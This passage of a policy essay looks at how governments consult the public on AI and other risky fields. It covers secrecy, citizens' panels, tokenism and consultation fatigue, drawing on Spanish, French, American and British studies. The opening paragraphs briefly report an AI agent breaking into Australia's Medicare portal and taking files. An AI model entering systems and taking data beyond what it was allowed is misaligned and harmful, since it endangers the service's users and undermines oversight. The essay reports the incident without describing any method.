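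The Medicare case offers a little evidence. Marles called the information the agent had taken "not particularly sensitive", and it has since become public. Neither the files nor the fact of the breach was a trade secret. Much of the delay occurred because a company wanted to be sure of its facts and officials wanted to manage the announcement. These motives are understandable, but they don't justify keeping people uninformed for long.

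Anyone who wants to withhold information could be required to say what harm publishing it would do, to whom, and for how long. Details of a flaw in a portal stop being dangerous once engineers have fixed that portal and any others built the same way. A training method may stay valuable for a year or two. California already has a mild version of this requirement. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

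### Consulting people about things they can't see

Other fields have faced this problem for decades, and the simplest approach has been to ask the public about rules instead of secret facts. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, used a survey and a citizens' panel to ask how people felt about security agencies processing personal data. Participants could consider different kinds of data, and whether a person or a machine would examine the data, without hearing about any real operation. Similarly, in July, before anyone in Australia knew there had been a break-in, Australians could have said how many hours a developer should get to report one.

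Britain's handling of nuclear waste shows what can happen without this openness. In the 1980s Nirex, the body responsible for disposing of much of the country's radioactive waste, drew up a shortlist of possible sites and kept it secret until 2005. Its plan for an underground laboratory near Sellafield ended in 1997, when the government refused permission. The independent Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, set up in 2003, met in public and asked people to compare burial with storage and other methods before anyone discussed locations. People could compare these methods without knowing how guards protect a particular store. In 2006 the committee recommended deep burial, in places where communities were willing to host it. Even with this openness, Cumbria's county council pulled out of the search for a site in 2013.

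People can't learn from rules whether the facts are as alarming as officials claim, so someone independent has to see the evidence. In 2016 the barrister David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. He and a small team with security clearance studied secret cases and published their findings while Parliament was still debating the bill on those powers. They accepted the operational case for three of the four powers and found the case for the fourth, large-scale hacking, not yet proven. That last finding made the others easier to believe, because a reviewer who never criticised anything would be hard to distinguish from a spokesman.

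Australia did not do this after the Medicare breach. Its taskforce was made up of government bodies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered and whose staff had been slow to see the warning. The government then published the review's recommendations but not the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles told the same press conference that the review showed "really good cybersecurity protections". He may be right, but readers can't check that without seeing the review.

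A redacted summary would have been better than a bare list of recommendations. It could have included the length of each delay, the warnings officials missed and the evidence for Marles's claim, without revealing the technical details of the flaw. The AI Act makes a similar compromise by requiring developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not a list of every item. The writer of a summary can mislead by omission, so the independent reviewer should confirm that nothing important is missing.

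A government could also let a citizens' panel see the secrets under oath. American courts already do something similar in trials involving classified evidence, where jurors need no security clearance and the judge can instruct them not to reveal what they hear. No well-known citizens' panel on policy has worked under comparable rules. If officials did require clearance, vetting would exclude some of the people chosen by lottery, and those who distrust the state might refuse it. Members also couldn't explain their reasons to the public, which would make it hard for an advisory panel to persuade people. A jury doesn't have this problem because its verdict binds the court without reasons.

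The American debate on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, combined several of these methods. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. A federal advisory board held public meetings, took comments, considered a published study of the risks and benefits, and made its recommendations in May 2016. The government kept its funding decision open while people argued about the rules, then ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals.

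The US government let the public comment on how it should judge dangerous experiments, but then applied the rules in secret. Officials did not publish the reviewers' names or reasons, so the public couldn't check whether they had followed the rules. In 2019, scientists protested after learning that two bird flu projects had passed review. The pause on virus research would also be hard to repeat for frontier AI. The government could stop the virus work it funded by withholding money, but private investors pay for most frontier models.

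## How common is tokenism, and what does it do to the people who take part?

When officials keep their reasons secret, as they did with risky virus research in the United States, people who commented can't tell whether anyone considered their comments. Some will call the exercise tokenism. Arnstein used that word for almost any consultation that left officials in charge, which makes the accusation true by definition. Under a narrower definition, which can be tested, an exercise is token if it gave the appearance of influence without a real chance of it.

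### Three signs of tokenism

An outsider can look for three signs:

- The organiser had already decided. It may have signed a contract, passed a budget or announced its choice before the consultation closed.
- What people said changed nothing. The final text matches the draft, or differs only in ways nobody asked for.
- The organiser gave no reasoned reply. Participants never learned what it accepted or rejected, and why.

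A decision made before the consultation is close to proof of tokenism, because nothing people wrote could have changed it. An unchanged text is weaker evidence, since officials may have ignored good arguments or may have read every response and found nothing better than their own draft. Outsiders need a reasoned reply to tell which happened, so if an organiser changes nothing and explains nothing, people can fairly assume it ignored them.

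A low adoption rate doesn't prove tokenism. Suppose a panel gives a health ministry 20 recommendations on AI in hospitals and the ministry accepts four. It explains publicly that ten of the others would need powers it doesn't have and six would cost more than its whole technology budget. A second ministry accepts 18 of its panel's 20 recommendations, but had already planned all 18. The second ministry has the higher adoption rate, but only the first panel could have changed its ministry's plans.

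To measure influence properly, researchers would need to know what the organiser would have done without the consultation. An organiser could write down what it plans to do before the consultation opens and publish that record afterwards. Researchers rarely have such a record, so most count what happened to people's proposals and look for patterns.

### What happens to citizens' proposals

The most detailed count comes from a study of Spanish local government. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 exercises that councils in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid held between 2007 and 2011. The exercises included participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off workshops. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each exercise and in 2014 used documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to them. They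 did not count a council's agreement to act unless the council had then acted.

Councils carried out 35% of the proposals in full and about 31% in part or in an altered form. They rejected or never carried out roughly 31%. Councils implemented every proposal in four of the 39 exercises and none in three.

The choice of proposals was far from random. The table gives the chance of full implementation that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

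| Comparison | More favourable case | Less favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the governing politicians and the responsible officials both fully support the proposal? | Yes: 46% | No: 17% |
| Did it fit the council's existing practice? | Yes: 42% | No: 26% |
| Did it come from a participatory budget? | Yes: 51% | No: 30% |

Proposals also did better if they were cheap or had outside funding. Proposals from exercises with a facilitator, outside experts and good information did better too, perhaps because a council that pays for these things already intends to listen. The size and wealth of the town made no measurable difference.

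Font and colleagues call this cherry-picking, and they suspect that councils would have carried out many of the successful proposals anyway. Any adoption rate can therefore overstate influence. The 17% adoption rate is more informative because it covers proposals that politicians or officials did not fully support.

Even these figures are probably a little too favourable. The worst exercises left no records to study, and council staff supplied much of the information. The researchers also had to establish years later who had supported what, and an official asked in 2014 about a successful footpath may well have wrongly remembered supporting it from the start.

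Citizens' panels seem to do better. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) reports that authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of cases, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%. These percentages cover only 55 of the 289 cases the OECD had collected. Those 55 are unlikely to be typical, because an authority that followed its panel's advice has more reason to publish the outcome than one that ignored it. The OECD's count had reached 716 panels by 2023, according to its *Citizen participation and deliberation*.

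The OECD is also less strict than Font and colleagues about what counts. It describes the same figures as recommendations "implemented" in one place and "accepted" in another. Such counts can also be inconsistent, as in the OECD report's account of a panel in Melbourne. In 2014, 43 residents advised the city council on a ten-year, A$5 billion financial plan. The council accepted 10 of their 11 recommendations according to the report's main text, but 95% of their proposals according to a box on the same page.

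Among exercises that left good records, few authorities seem to have done nothing with what they received. This happened in three of 39 exercises in Spain and six of 55 in the OECD's sample. Nobody knows the rate among exercises without good records. Selective listening is much more common, and whether it is tokenism depends on what the organiser had promised.

### The French climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how much the promise made to participants matters. After the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 people chosen by lottery to propose socially fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, according to *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021).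 Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filters" to Parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation, but he later reserved three vetoes for himself, which he called jokers.

The members delivered 149 proposals. Macron used his three vetoes and said he would take up the other 146, or 98%. Later counts of the proposals taken up are much lower.

| Count | Adopted unchanged | Changed or adopted in part | Not adopted |
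|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone 4, as the climate law was being completed in 2021 | 18 of 149 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | The remaining 29% |

The climate consultancy Carbone 4 thought the result of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate fell far short of expectations. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, concluded that the convention had achieved more than people generally assume. Carbone 4 counted fewer proposals adopted unchanged than they did, but also fewer that had come to nothing.

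Timing explains some of the difference. Macron counted what he intended to do, Carbone 4 made its count soon after Parliament had dealt with the law, and the 2025 study was late enough to include what the government had put into practice. A measure can become law years before the government issues the decree it needs, and a government can return to an idea it first rejected.

The rest is a matter of judgement, mainly about the middle column. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours by train, which affected only a handful of routes. One analyst could call this partial adoption and another a rejection presented as a concession. Most of the proposals in that column can be read either way, so an analyst can reach an encouraging or a damning total without making a factual error.

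By the three signs, the convention was not token. The decisions were open when it met, and Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of its ideas were new to the established political debate. The government did pick selectively, preferring incentives to regulation and responding better to detailed proposals. But the combined 71% for full and partial implementation compares well with about 66% in Spain, where most proposals were much smaller.

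The members were still angry at their last session, in February 2021, and gave the government 3 out of 10, according to *What went wrong with the French climate convention*. The article adds that some regretted refusing to put most of their proposals to a referendum, where they might have won. Macron had offered something near the top of the IAP2 Spectrum and delivered something nearer the middle. He could not have guaranteed more, because Parliament can amend any bill. Courant calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it can't keep. Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, want clearer commitments about how an authority will follow up an assembly's proposals (Giraudet, 2022). One of them sat on the convention's governance committee, so their recommendation is partly self-criticism.

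An organiser can therefore break its promise without having run a token exercise. For the people involved the difference may not matter much.

### Whose comments change American rules?

Most people who respond to a consultation send a comment rather than join a panel. The best evidence on what comments achieve comes from the United States, where researchers can compare a federal agency's draft rule, the comments on it and the final rule.

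Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

Part of the reason is who writes the detailed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated companies sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, which the agency had to answer for its rule to survive in court, and dominated the informal meetings. Groups speaking for the people the rules protected sent only a few general comments. The article argues against the whole procedure, but its account of who sent which comments fits the earlier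 findings.

However, later research by Maraam Dwidar (interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*) found that agencies do change rules in response to interest groups, especially when different kinds of organisation comment together. So a small charity may have more influence if it joins a varied coalition than if it comments alone.

Large numbers of comments seem to achieve little by themselves. Balla and colleagues studied 22 environmental rules and 1,049 letter-writing campaigns. They found that the agency was more likely to cite long, sophisticated comments than form letters, and that its changes to the rules matched the long comments better. In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord considers this comparison misleading because the same organisation often sends both, with its lawyers writing the long comment and its campaigners collecting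 the signatures. He therefore asked whether whole coalitions got what they wanted more often when they mobilised the public.

He found little evidence that they did, at least directly. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress took their side, and public campaigns made members more likely to get involved. But public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, and members sided disproportionately with business coalitions. The study can't rule out some effect from public pressure, because groups may pick the rules they campaign on based on whether they expect to win or lose.

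The agencies have a legal reason for giving little weight to the number of comments on each side. In a reply that Judge-Lord quotes, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that counting submissions for and against might give some idea of public interest, but that it had to base its decision on the facts and the law. This position is reasonable if people are told about it before they comment.

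### When are officials willing to listen?

Officials' attitudes matter because officials decide how much weight each response gets. In *When Will Public Officials Listen?*, Migchelbrink and Van de Walle (2019) tested these attitudes among 890 officials of the city of Antwerp. Each official read short made-up cases in which a colleague had asked residents about a new playground, or about replacing bicycle stands with benches. The researchers randomly varied whether many more or far fewer people had responded than expected, and whether the respondents were a representative group or "a select group of active local residents". The officials then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly their own recommendation would depend on what the residents had said.

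The playground results work out at the following averages.

| | Unrepresentative group | Representative group |
|---|---|---|
| Low turnout | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| High turnout | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Officials' willingness to use public input fell below the middle of the scale only when the response was both small and unrepresentative. Migchelbrink and Van de Walle conclude that representativeness matters more than turnout. But the gap is modest, and turnout has the larger standardised effect in their results, so it is safer to say that both matter.

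Officials who received no information about who had taken part were nearly as willing to listen as those who heard that a large, representative group had. They seem to assume that participation is useful until something gives them a reason to doubt it. An organiser that honestly reports a skewed response may therefore make officials less willing to listen than if it had said nothing about who took part.

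The experiment used hypothetical cases about benches and playgrounds in one city, and people tend to describe themselves as better listeners than they are. It also left out the factor that mattered most in Spain, whether officials liked the proposal in the first place. But it does suggest one way tokenism can arise without bad faith. A department runs an open call, gets answers from the usual people, and then discounts those answers because of who gave them. Its choice of method made that outcome likely from the start.

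### What being ignored does to people

Psychologists have studied how people react to having a say but no influence since the 1970s, and their results conflict. In an experiment that Robert Folger published in 1977, boys did paid work for a "manager" who decided how to split the earnings. Only some of the boys could tell him what they thought was fair. When pay stayed low, the boys who had spoken up were less satisfied than those who had never had the chance. Researchers call this the frustration effect.

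More often, studies find that people tend to accept an outcome more readily, even a bad one, if they had a say beforehand. Folger and his colleagues named this the fair process effect two years later. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work target before it was set, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who knew that their comments could change nothing thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

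Organisers who ignore the views they collect may not get even the limited credit that this finding suggests. The students had spent only minutes on the task, and the person setting the target gained nothing by ignoring them. In Folger's experiment, the manager profited from the low pay, and the boys saw the same thing happen repeatedly. Most consultations on contested subjects are more like Folger's experiment, because participants care about the outcome, can discuss their experience with others and often suspect that the organiser stands to gain.

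*Voice Is Not Enough* (Ulbig, 2008) found a similar pattern in politics, using survey answers to compare people who felt they had a say in government with people who felt they also had influence. In some comparisons, people who felt they had a say but no influence trusted the government less than people who felt they had no say. A survey can't show whether feeling ignored lowered their trust, since people who already distrust the government are more likely to think it ignores them.

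In an experiment reported in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), van Dijk and Lefevere asked 3,102 people in Belgium to read about a political decision. In some versions politicians decided by themselves, and in others they first consulted a citizens' panel and then either followed or disregarded its advice. Compared with decisions made without a panel, support was higher when the government adopted all the panel's recommendations and lower when it adopted none. On this evidence, a government that doesn't expect to use a panel's advice would do better not to ask for it.

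*Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2022) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, people who disliked a decision still thought it fairer when citizens had taken part than when politicians had decided alone. But being outvoted by other citizens is a different experience from having a minister set aside your panel's conclusion, because then only the minister is to blame.

The Belgian respondents were members of the public who only read about a panel. People who have given up seven weekends to serve on one probably react more strongly, as the French grade of 3 out of 10 suggests. That may not make them refuse to take part again, since anger can also make people more active.

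### Does a reasoned reply soften the blow?

Research on explaining unwelcome decisions is encouraging, although most of it comes from workplaces. *To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined results from 54 samples of people who had received bad news, such as a pay cut or a rejected application. Those who got an adequate explanation thought the decision fairer and were less inclined to retaliate. Explanations worked better when decision-makers said that circumstances had left them no choice (an excuse) than when they took responsibility and defended the decision (a justification).

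A minister who says that the law prevented her from accepting a proposal will probably meet less anger than one who says she disagreed with it, which creates a temptation to lie about the law. A reply that soothes people with a false reason is worse than an honest one that annoys them. Studies that measure only satisfaction can't show which reply is honest.

There is less evidence on citizens' panels. The OECD found that authorities discussed the recommendations face to face with members in two-thirds of the 103 cases for which it had data, and followed up with them individually in a quarter. It did not record whether authorities gave reasons or how members felt about those reasons. In a good example of follow-up, Melbourne's council called its panel back seven months later and printed the recommendations in the plan, in the members' own words, with its decision on each. But the council had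 accepted nearly all of them, so the case can't show whether explanations would have consoled a disappointed panel.

The French convention suggests that a prompt reply isn't enough. Its members handed over their proposals on 21 June 2020 and met Macron at the Élysée Palace eight days later, according to CESE, the advisory council that organised the convention. He told them that nearly everything would go ahead, which probably made the later disappointment greater. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that giving reasons reduces the damage, but doesn't remove it, when the reasons are true, specific and consistent with the original promise. No experiment described here tests all three conditions on people who served on a panel.

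### How far do these findings apply to AI?

There is no equivalent of the Spanish study for AI, and a few cases that attracted attention can't show how common tokenism is. The nearest is Aaronson and Moreno's comparison of Australia, the United States and Colombia, which judged that none of the three governments had really changed its policy because of the comments. Colombia's exercise shows two of the three signs: the text barely changed, and the ministry didn't say what it had accepted. Britain's copyright consultation shows neither, since ministers dropped their preferred option and said so. Canada published what people said but didn't explain why it disagreed with those who wanted caution.

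Most of the proposals in the Spanish results were small, such as a walking trail or a business incubator, and councils still rejected the expensive and challenging ones much more often. A recommendation to delay a frontier model would be expensive and challenging for almost everyone who could act on it. If the same pattern holds, governments should adopt fewer than 35% of AI panels' proposals, and mostly ones they already favour, such as AI literacy.

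The American findings probably apply more directly, because comments on AI rules go through the same kind of process. Developers can supply test data and legal analysis that an agency has to address, and most other respondents can't. The imbalance may be worse than in chemicals regulation, where independent toxicologists can buy the substance and test it themselves.

It is harder to say how participants would react, because nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on being ignored with people who took part in an AI consultation. A developer that consults the public about its own product meets all the conditions that appear to produce Folger's frustration effect, since it profits from one of the answers, decides alone, and may come back with similar questions every year. A government starts from a better position but could easily repeat Macron's mistake. If a minister promises a panel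 that its advice on a dangerous model will count, and the developer then releases the model from another country, the minister will have listened honestly but never had the power to act on the advice.

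## Is consultation fatigue real, and what causes it?

Consultation fatigue is a fall in people's willingness or ability to take part in consultations, or in the quality of what they contribute, after repeated requests. Practitioners use the term both when people stop responding because they have had too many requests and when they stop because a minister set aside their earlier advice. The OECD asks governments to minimise consultation fatigue but doesn't define it. Researchers have hardly ever measured it in consultations, so the best evidence comes from student surveys, elections and pothole reports.

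### Three problems with one name

People use "consultation fatigue" for three separate problems: members of the public stop responding, organisations run out of staff time, and officials can't read everything they receive. A shorter questionnaire might bring back some members of the public, but a charity with only one policy officer would still be short of staff.

| Problem | How to measure it | What exists |
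|---|---|---|
| Members of the public stop answering | Invite a random half of a mailing list to an extra consultation, then invite everyone to the next one and compare response rates | Experiments on student surveys, but apparently none on government consultations |
| Organisations run out of staff time | Record the hours each response takes and the invitations turned down for lack of staff | A British survey from around 2010, which reached only organisations that had responded |
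| Officials can't read what arrives | Record how many responses a person read in full, and how long the team had before the decision | Cost estimates and evaluations of sorting software |

The officials' backlog can cause fatigue in the people they consult, because a team that had no time to read the responses is unlikely to write a convincing reply. The backlog itself isn't fatigue in the strict sense, since the officials are the ones asking.

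A low response rate doesn't prove fatigue either. *Who wants to be consulted?*, from the Consultation Institute, a British body that trains people to run consultations, cites 2016 Hansard Society research in which 22% of people said they would respond to a consultation and 7% had done so. The institute adds that traditional consultations rarely draw responses from more than 1% of the public. Most people who don't respond to a consultation have therefore never responded to one, so they can't be tired of doing so.

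A low public response can easily be mistaken for consultation fatigue. The Scottish Law Commission published a discussion paper on the mental element in homicide and heard from judges, lawyers, academics and the police, but from no members of the public. It then spent about a year hiring a research company, which paid 36 people to give their views. The Law Society of Ireland's *Consultation fatigue reality in law reform* (2025) reports that the commission's chair, Lady Paton, described the case at a conference in September 2025. Her account gives no sign that people were tired of being consulted. More likely, few had heard of the paper, and even fewer felt qualified to respond.

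### Too many requests, or requests that lead to nothing?

The two main explanations for real fatigue are overload, where people get more requests than they have time for, and disappointment, where they stop taking part because their earlier contributions changed nothing.

A formula from research on voting helps to separate them. Kostelka (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, gives the standard version:

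Participation = B × P − C + D

B is the benefit a person expects if she gets her way, P is the chance that taking part will get her that outcome, C is the time and effort it takes, and D is the satisfaction of having done her duty. Overload raises C, and disappointment lowers P, or at least people's estimate of it.

Suppose a nurse would give 20 hours of her time for a sensible rule on AI in hospitals, and thinks that responding to a consultation has a one in ten chance of securing it. Responding is then worth two hours to her, so she fills in a form that takes an hour and a half. After two responses that changed nothing, she puts the chance at one in 20. Responding is now worth only an hour, so she stops, even though she gets requests no more often than before. Or she may still put the chance at one in ten, but this is her fifth form this month and she has no free evenings left, so an hour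 and a half is much harder to spare than it used to be.

The nurse looks equally tired in both versions, but the explanations predict different things.

| What the organiser does | If overload is the cause | If disappointment is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Asks half as often, but still ignores the answers | Responses recover | Responses stay low |
| Asks as often, but shows what the answers changed | Responses stay low | Responses recover |
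| Asks nothing for a year | Responses recover | Responses stay low while people remember |

An organiser could test this by randomly varying how many earlier invitations people receive and whether they learn what came of their answers. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on government consultations.

### The practitioners' dispute

Consultation professionals disagree about whether fatigue exists. The Consultation Institute's *Consultation fatigue* says it does. On its account, when an organiser keeps consulting the same community, people with little time or confidence drop out first, along with those who feel their earlier contributions made little difference. Experienced and organised respondents remain, and they increasingly agree with each other. The organiser could then mistake the loss of dissenters for consensus.

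That is plausible and would be serious if true, but the institute refers to research without naming any studies. It also overstates the law by saying that an authority can't meet the Gunning requirement of conscientious consideration if fatigue has distorted who responded. That requirement is about how an authority treats the responses it receives, and the Gunning principles deal much less with who should respond.

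The institute has also published the opposite view. *The myth of consultation fatigue*, by Miles, an engagement specialist at Transport for London, argues that people always have opinions, and that their reluctance to share them has nothing to do with how often they are asked. A consultation competes with many other demands on their attention, so the organiser has to make it compelling. Miles offers no data either, and he doesn't address the difference between having an opinion and spending an evening writing it down for a transport authority. But he is right that when people ignore a dull invitation, organisers can mistake their lack of interest for fatigue.

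Speakers at the law reform conference blamed consultation fatigue on how officials consult. Richard Barrett of Ireland's Law Reform Commission said consultation exhaustion was real there, and questioned papers with 70 or 80 questions. David Plater, from South Australia's law reform institute, said his body had moved away from issues papers of up to 300 pages towards short fact sheets. An Aboriginal elder had told him that consultation must be honest, respectful and ongoing, which Plater took to mean going back to people with the result even when it isn't what they wanted. That would mean more contact with the community, so the advice fits disappointment as a cause of fatigue better than overload. David Hertzell, of Britain's Law Commission, had no trouble getting commercial organisations to respond, because they "want to lobby on the issues concerned".

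*The Invisible Crisis of Democracy* (Demirci, 2026) coins the term "civic fatigue" for the exhaustion that follows repeated invitations to take part in something that produces no meaningful outcome. The definition combines both causes, repetition and the lack of results, and the paper is a conceptual argument with illustrative cases. Like the practitioners' accounts, it therefore can't show how much each cause contributes.

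Consultancies sell consultations, or training in how to run them, and the institute's article on fatigue ends by advertising its courses and coaching. These firms have good reason to tell clients that fatigue comes from poor technique, which they can fix, and little reason to tell them to consult less often. Officials who would rather not consult are tempted to say that the public is consulted too often, because sparing a tired public sounds better than avoiding criticism. Practitioners' accounts are therefore a poor guide to how common fatigue is, though they are a good source of ideas about its causes.

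### Evidence for overload

The clearest evidence comes from two randomised experiments at an American college, reported in *Multiple Surveys of Students and Survey Fatigue* (Porter, Whitcomb and Weitzer, 2004). In spring 2001, the researchers randomly divided 649 final-year students into two groups and sent one group a seven-page questionnaire. Shortly afterwards, they sent everyone a second survey. Of the students who received only the second survey, 67% answered it, compared with 57% of those who received both.

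In the other experiment, in 2002–03, researchers divided 576 first-year students into four groups of 144 and sent them between one and four online surveys. A survey about the college's dining services went out in late November. The response rate was 68% among students who had received no earlier requests, 58% among those who had received one and 46% among those who had received two.

Disappointment can't easily explain these results, because the surveys came within weeks of each other, too soon for students to have seen whether the college acted on their answers. But by March, students who had received only the dining survey were about as likely to respond to another one as students who had received none (63% and 60%). The response rate was 47% both for students who had received two earlier surveys and for those who had received three, so the extra survey didn't lower it further. Porter and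 colleagues suspect that a core of reliable respondents answers any survey. They also think the topic matters, because the biggest fall in March followed a long and intrusive survey about alcohol and drugs.

Other research on surveys has had mixed results. *Breakoff and unit nonresponse across web surveys* found that people invited to several surveys in a short period were less likely to respond. Porter and colleagues discuss two earlier studies. One found that participation fell strongly as the number of previous contacts rose, while the other, on farmers surveyed by the US Department of Agriculture, found no relationship. They also cite research at the US Air Force Academy, where 97% of cadets who responded felt at least somewhat oversurveyed. When the cadets explained what they meant, they described surveys that were frequent and also seemed irrelevant to their daily lives.

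Elections provide evidence on a much larger scale. Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues (2023), in *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout*, examined all significant elections and referendums in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019, together with two natural experiments and survey data. Frequent elections lowered turnout even in the most important contests and made parties less effective at getting people to vote. Their index of election frequency gives less weight to older elections, which suits an effect that wears off.

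Frequent voting discourages people with little interest in politics more than those who are highly interested. According to LSE's *Holding frequent national elections may lead to lower turnout in European Parliament elections* (2021), the likelihood that a person with little interest votes falls from 79.9% to 63% as the number of elections rises from none to seven. For highly interested people, it falls by only 3.9 points. These levels look too high, since only about half of the electorate voted in the 2019 European elections, so the difference between the two groups' declines is more informative. If consultations work the same way, each extra one makes enthusiasts a larger share of respondents.

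People's sense of duty to vote also seems to weaken when elections are frequent. Kostelka asked 12,221 people in Czechia, France, Poland, Romania and Slovakia to judge a man called Peter, who normally votes but had skipped a parliamentary election because he was busy at work. Some were told it was the only election that year, and others that Peter had already voted in one or three more. Respondents rated his decision from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable). The average was about 4.5 when there had been no other election and 4.9 when there had been three. The change was small, but people who saw voting as a duty or followed politics closely became more lenient by about as much as everyone else.

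This is consistent with the larger fall in turnout among uninterested people. An enthusiast may forgive Peter and still vote because she enjoys it. Elections are an imperfect comparison with consultations, because voting takes a few minutes, most people regard it as a duty, and somebody always wins. Few people feel guilty about ignoring a call for evidence on AI, so organisers have much less goodwill to rely on.

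### Evidence for disappointment

The best data on disappointment come from FixMyStreet, a British website where anyone can report a pothole or broken street light. The site forwards the report to the council, and the council or another user can later mark the problem as fixed. Nobody invites people to use the site, so overload is hardly a factor. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, 2017) analysed 399,364 reports made by 154,957 people between 2007 and 2013.

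They wanted to know whether people whose first problem was fixed went on to report another. Because someone who returns to the site to record a repair is already keener than average, they left out everyone who had marked their own problem as fixed and counted only repairs that somebody else had recorded within 35 days. They then checked whether the person sent another report during the rest of the year, taking account of the council, the date and whether the first report included a photo, which is a rough sign of keenness.

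Sjoberg and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of people would report again without a recorded repair and 18.2% after one, an increase of 57%. They don't claim to have proved that repairs caused the increase, since people who write better reports may both get more repairs and be more persistent. The effect on the total number of reports was smaller, and long-term use depended more on how keen people were to begin with. Even after a repair, more than four in five people didn't report again within the year, though some may have had nothing else to report.

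A pothole is also an unusually clear case, because the person who reported it can see whether the council has filled it. Someone who comments on a safety framework for AI models may wait a year for the final text and, without a reasoned reply, still not know whether the comment made a difference.

Studies of over-researched communities suggest the same. The sociologist Tom Clark interviewed qualitative researchers about "research fatigue" and reported in 2008 that people were likely to complain of it when repeated studies brought no visible change or interfered with their own priorities. In 2013, Mayssoun Sukarieh and Stuart Tannock described Shatila, a Palestinian refugee camp in Beirut that academics and journalists often visit. Residents objected to the number of visitors, and also to researchers who raised hopes of improvement, left, and built careers on what they had learned. These are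 interview studies in places chosen because people were already complaining, so they can't show how much of the resentment would have disappeared if the research had been useful.

Overload and disappointment both have support as explanations, and they may work over different periods. At the college, overload appeared within weeks and had weakened by the following term, although students with two or three earlier surveys were still clearly less willing to answer than those with none. Disappointment depends on what people remember, and the experiments on being ignored suggest that it can also turn them against the decision. Spacing out requests will bring back some responses, but it gives people who concluded that answering was pointless no reason to change their minds.

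### Why organisations keep answering

Disappointment has not stopped many British organisations from responding to government consultations. For *Groups and the Limited Pluralism of the Set-Piece Consultation*, the LSE GV314 Group, a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics, surveyed organisations that had responded to any of 44 consultations by 12 ministries in the year to January 2010, and received 383 replies. Asked about consultations in general, 56% agreed that the government had usually made up its mind beforehand, and 12% disagreed.

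They still put in a lot of work. The average organisation received about 23 requests a year, answered 77.5% of them and spent 2.06 days on each response. The group estimates the total at more than nine weeks of one person's time a year, but multiplying its averages gives about 37 working days, or seven and a half weeks. The higher figure would be right only if organisations answered every request. Either amount of work is a heavy burden for a charity with one policy officer.

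Of the organisations surveyed, 60% gave their members' concerns as a reason for responding and 32% called it their main reason, while only 14% said their main reason was to offer facts. Almost a quarter said they responded because the ministry expected them to, although few called this their main reason. A trade association that did not respond on a new tax would have to explain its silence to the companies that pay its subscriptions, a pressure that members of the public do not face.

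Responding also seemed to make a small difference. Among organisations that had read the government's published reply, 62% thought the responses had changed details of its proposals, 14% thought they had changed its direction, and 25% saw no change. The LSE GV314 Group concludes that respondents mostly don't expect to change the main decision but see a fair chance of adjusting the details. In the formula, P is low for the policy as a whole and much higher for its details.

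Experience seems to make people more cynical about consultations without making them stop responding. Of the respondents who had answered more than 20 consultations, 63% thought the government made its decision before consulting, compared with 36% of first-timers. However, there were only 25 first-timers, and the link between experience and cynicism was not statistically significant. The survey also reached only organisations that had recently answered a consultation, so it missed any that had given up in disgust or lost their policy officer.

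### Thirteen EU calls in seven months

People who follow AI policy may be overloaded, because they face many requests for their views at once. The table lists 13 calls for views on digital and AI rules that the European Commission opened between April and September 2025. The count is the author's own and probably incomplete. It uses the deadlines first announced, though the Commission later extended some of them.

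| Subject | Opened in 2025 | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Apply AI Strategy, on the use of AI in industry and public services | 9 April | 4 June |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | 9 April | 4 June |
| Revision of the Cybersecurity Act | 11 April | 20 June |
| Guidelines on general-purpose AI models | 22 April | 22 May |
| Guidelines on protecting children online | 13 May | 10 June |
| Data Union Strategy | 23 May | 18 July |
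| Rules on high-risk AI systems | 6 June | 18 July |
| Digital Networks Act | 6 June | 11 July |
| Review of the Digital Markets Act | 3 July | 24 September |
| Digital Fairness Act, on consumer protection online | 17 July | 9 October |
| Guidelines and code of practice on AI transparency | 4 September | 2 October |
| Digital omnibus, on simplifying digital laws | 16 September | 14 October |
| Guidance on reporting serious AI incidents | 26 September | 7 November |

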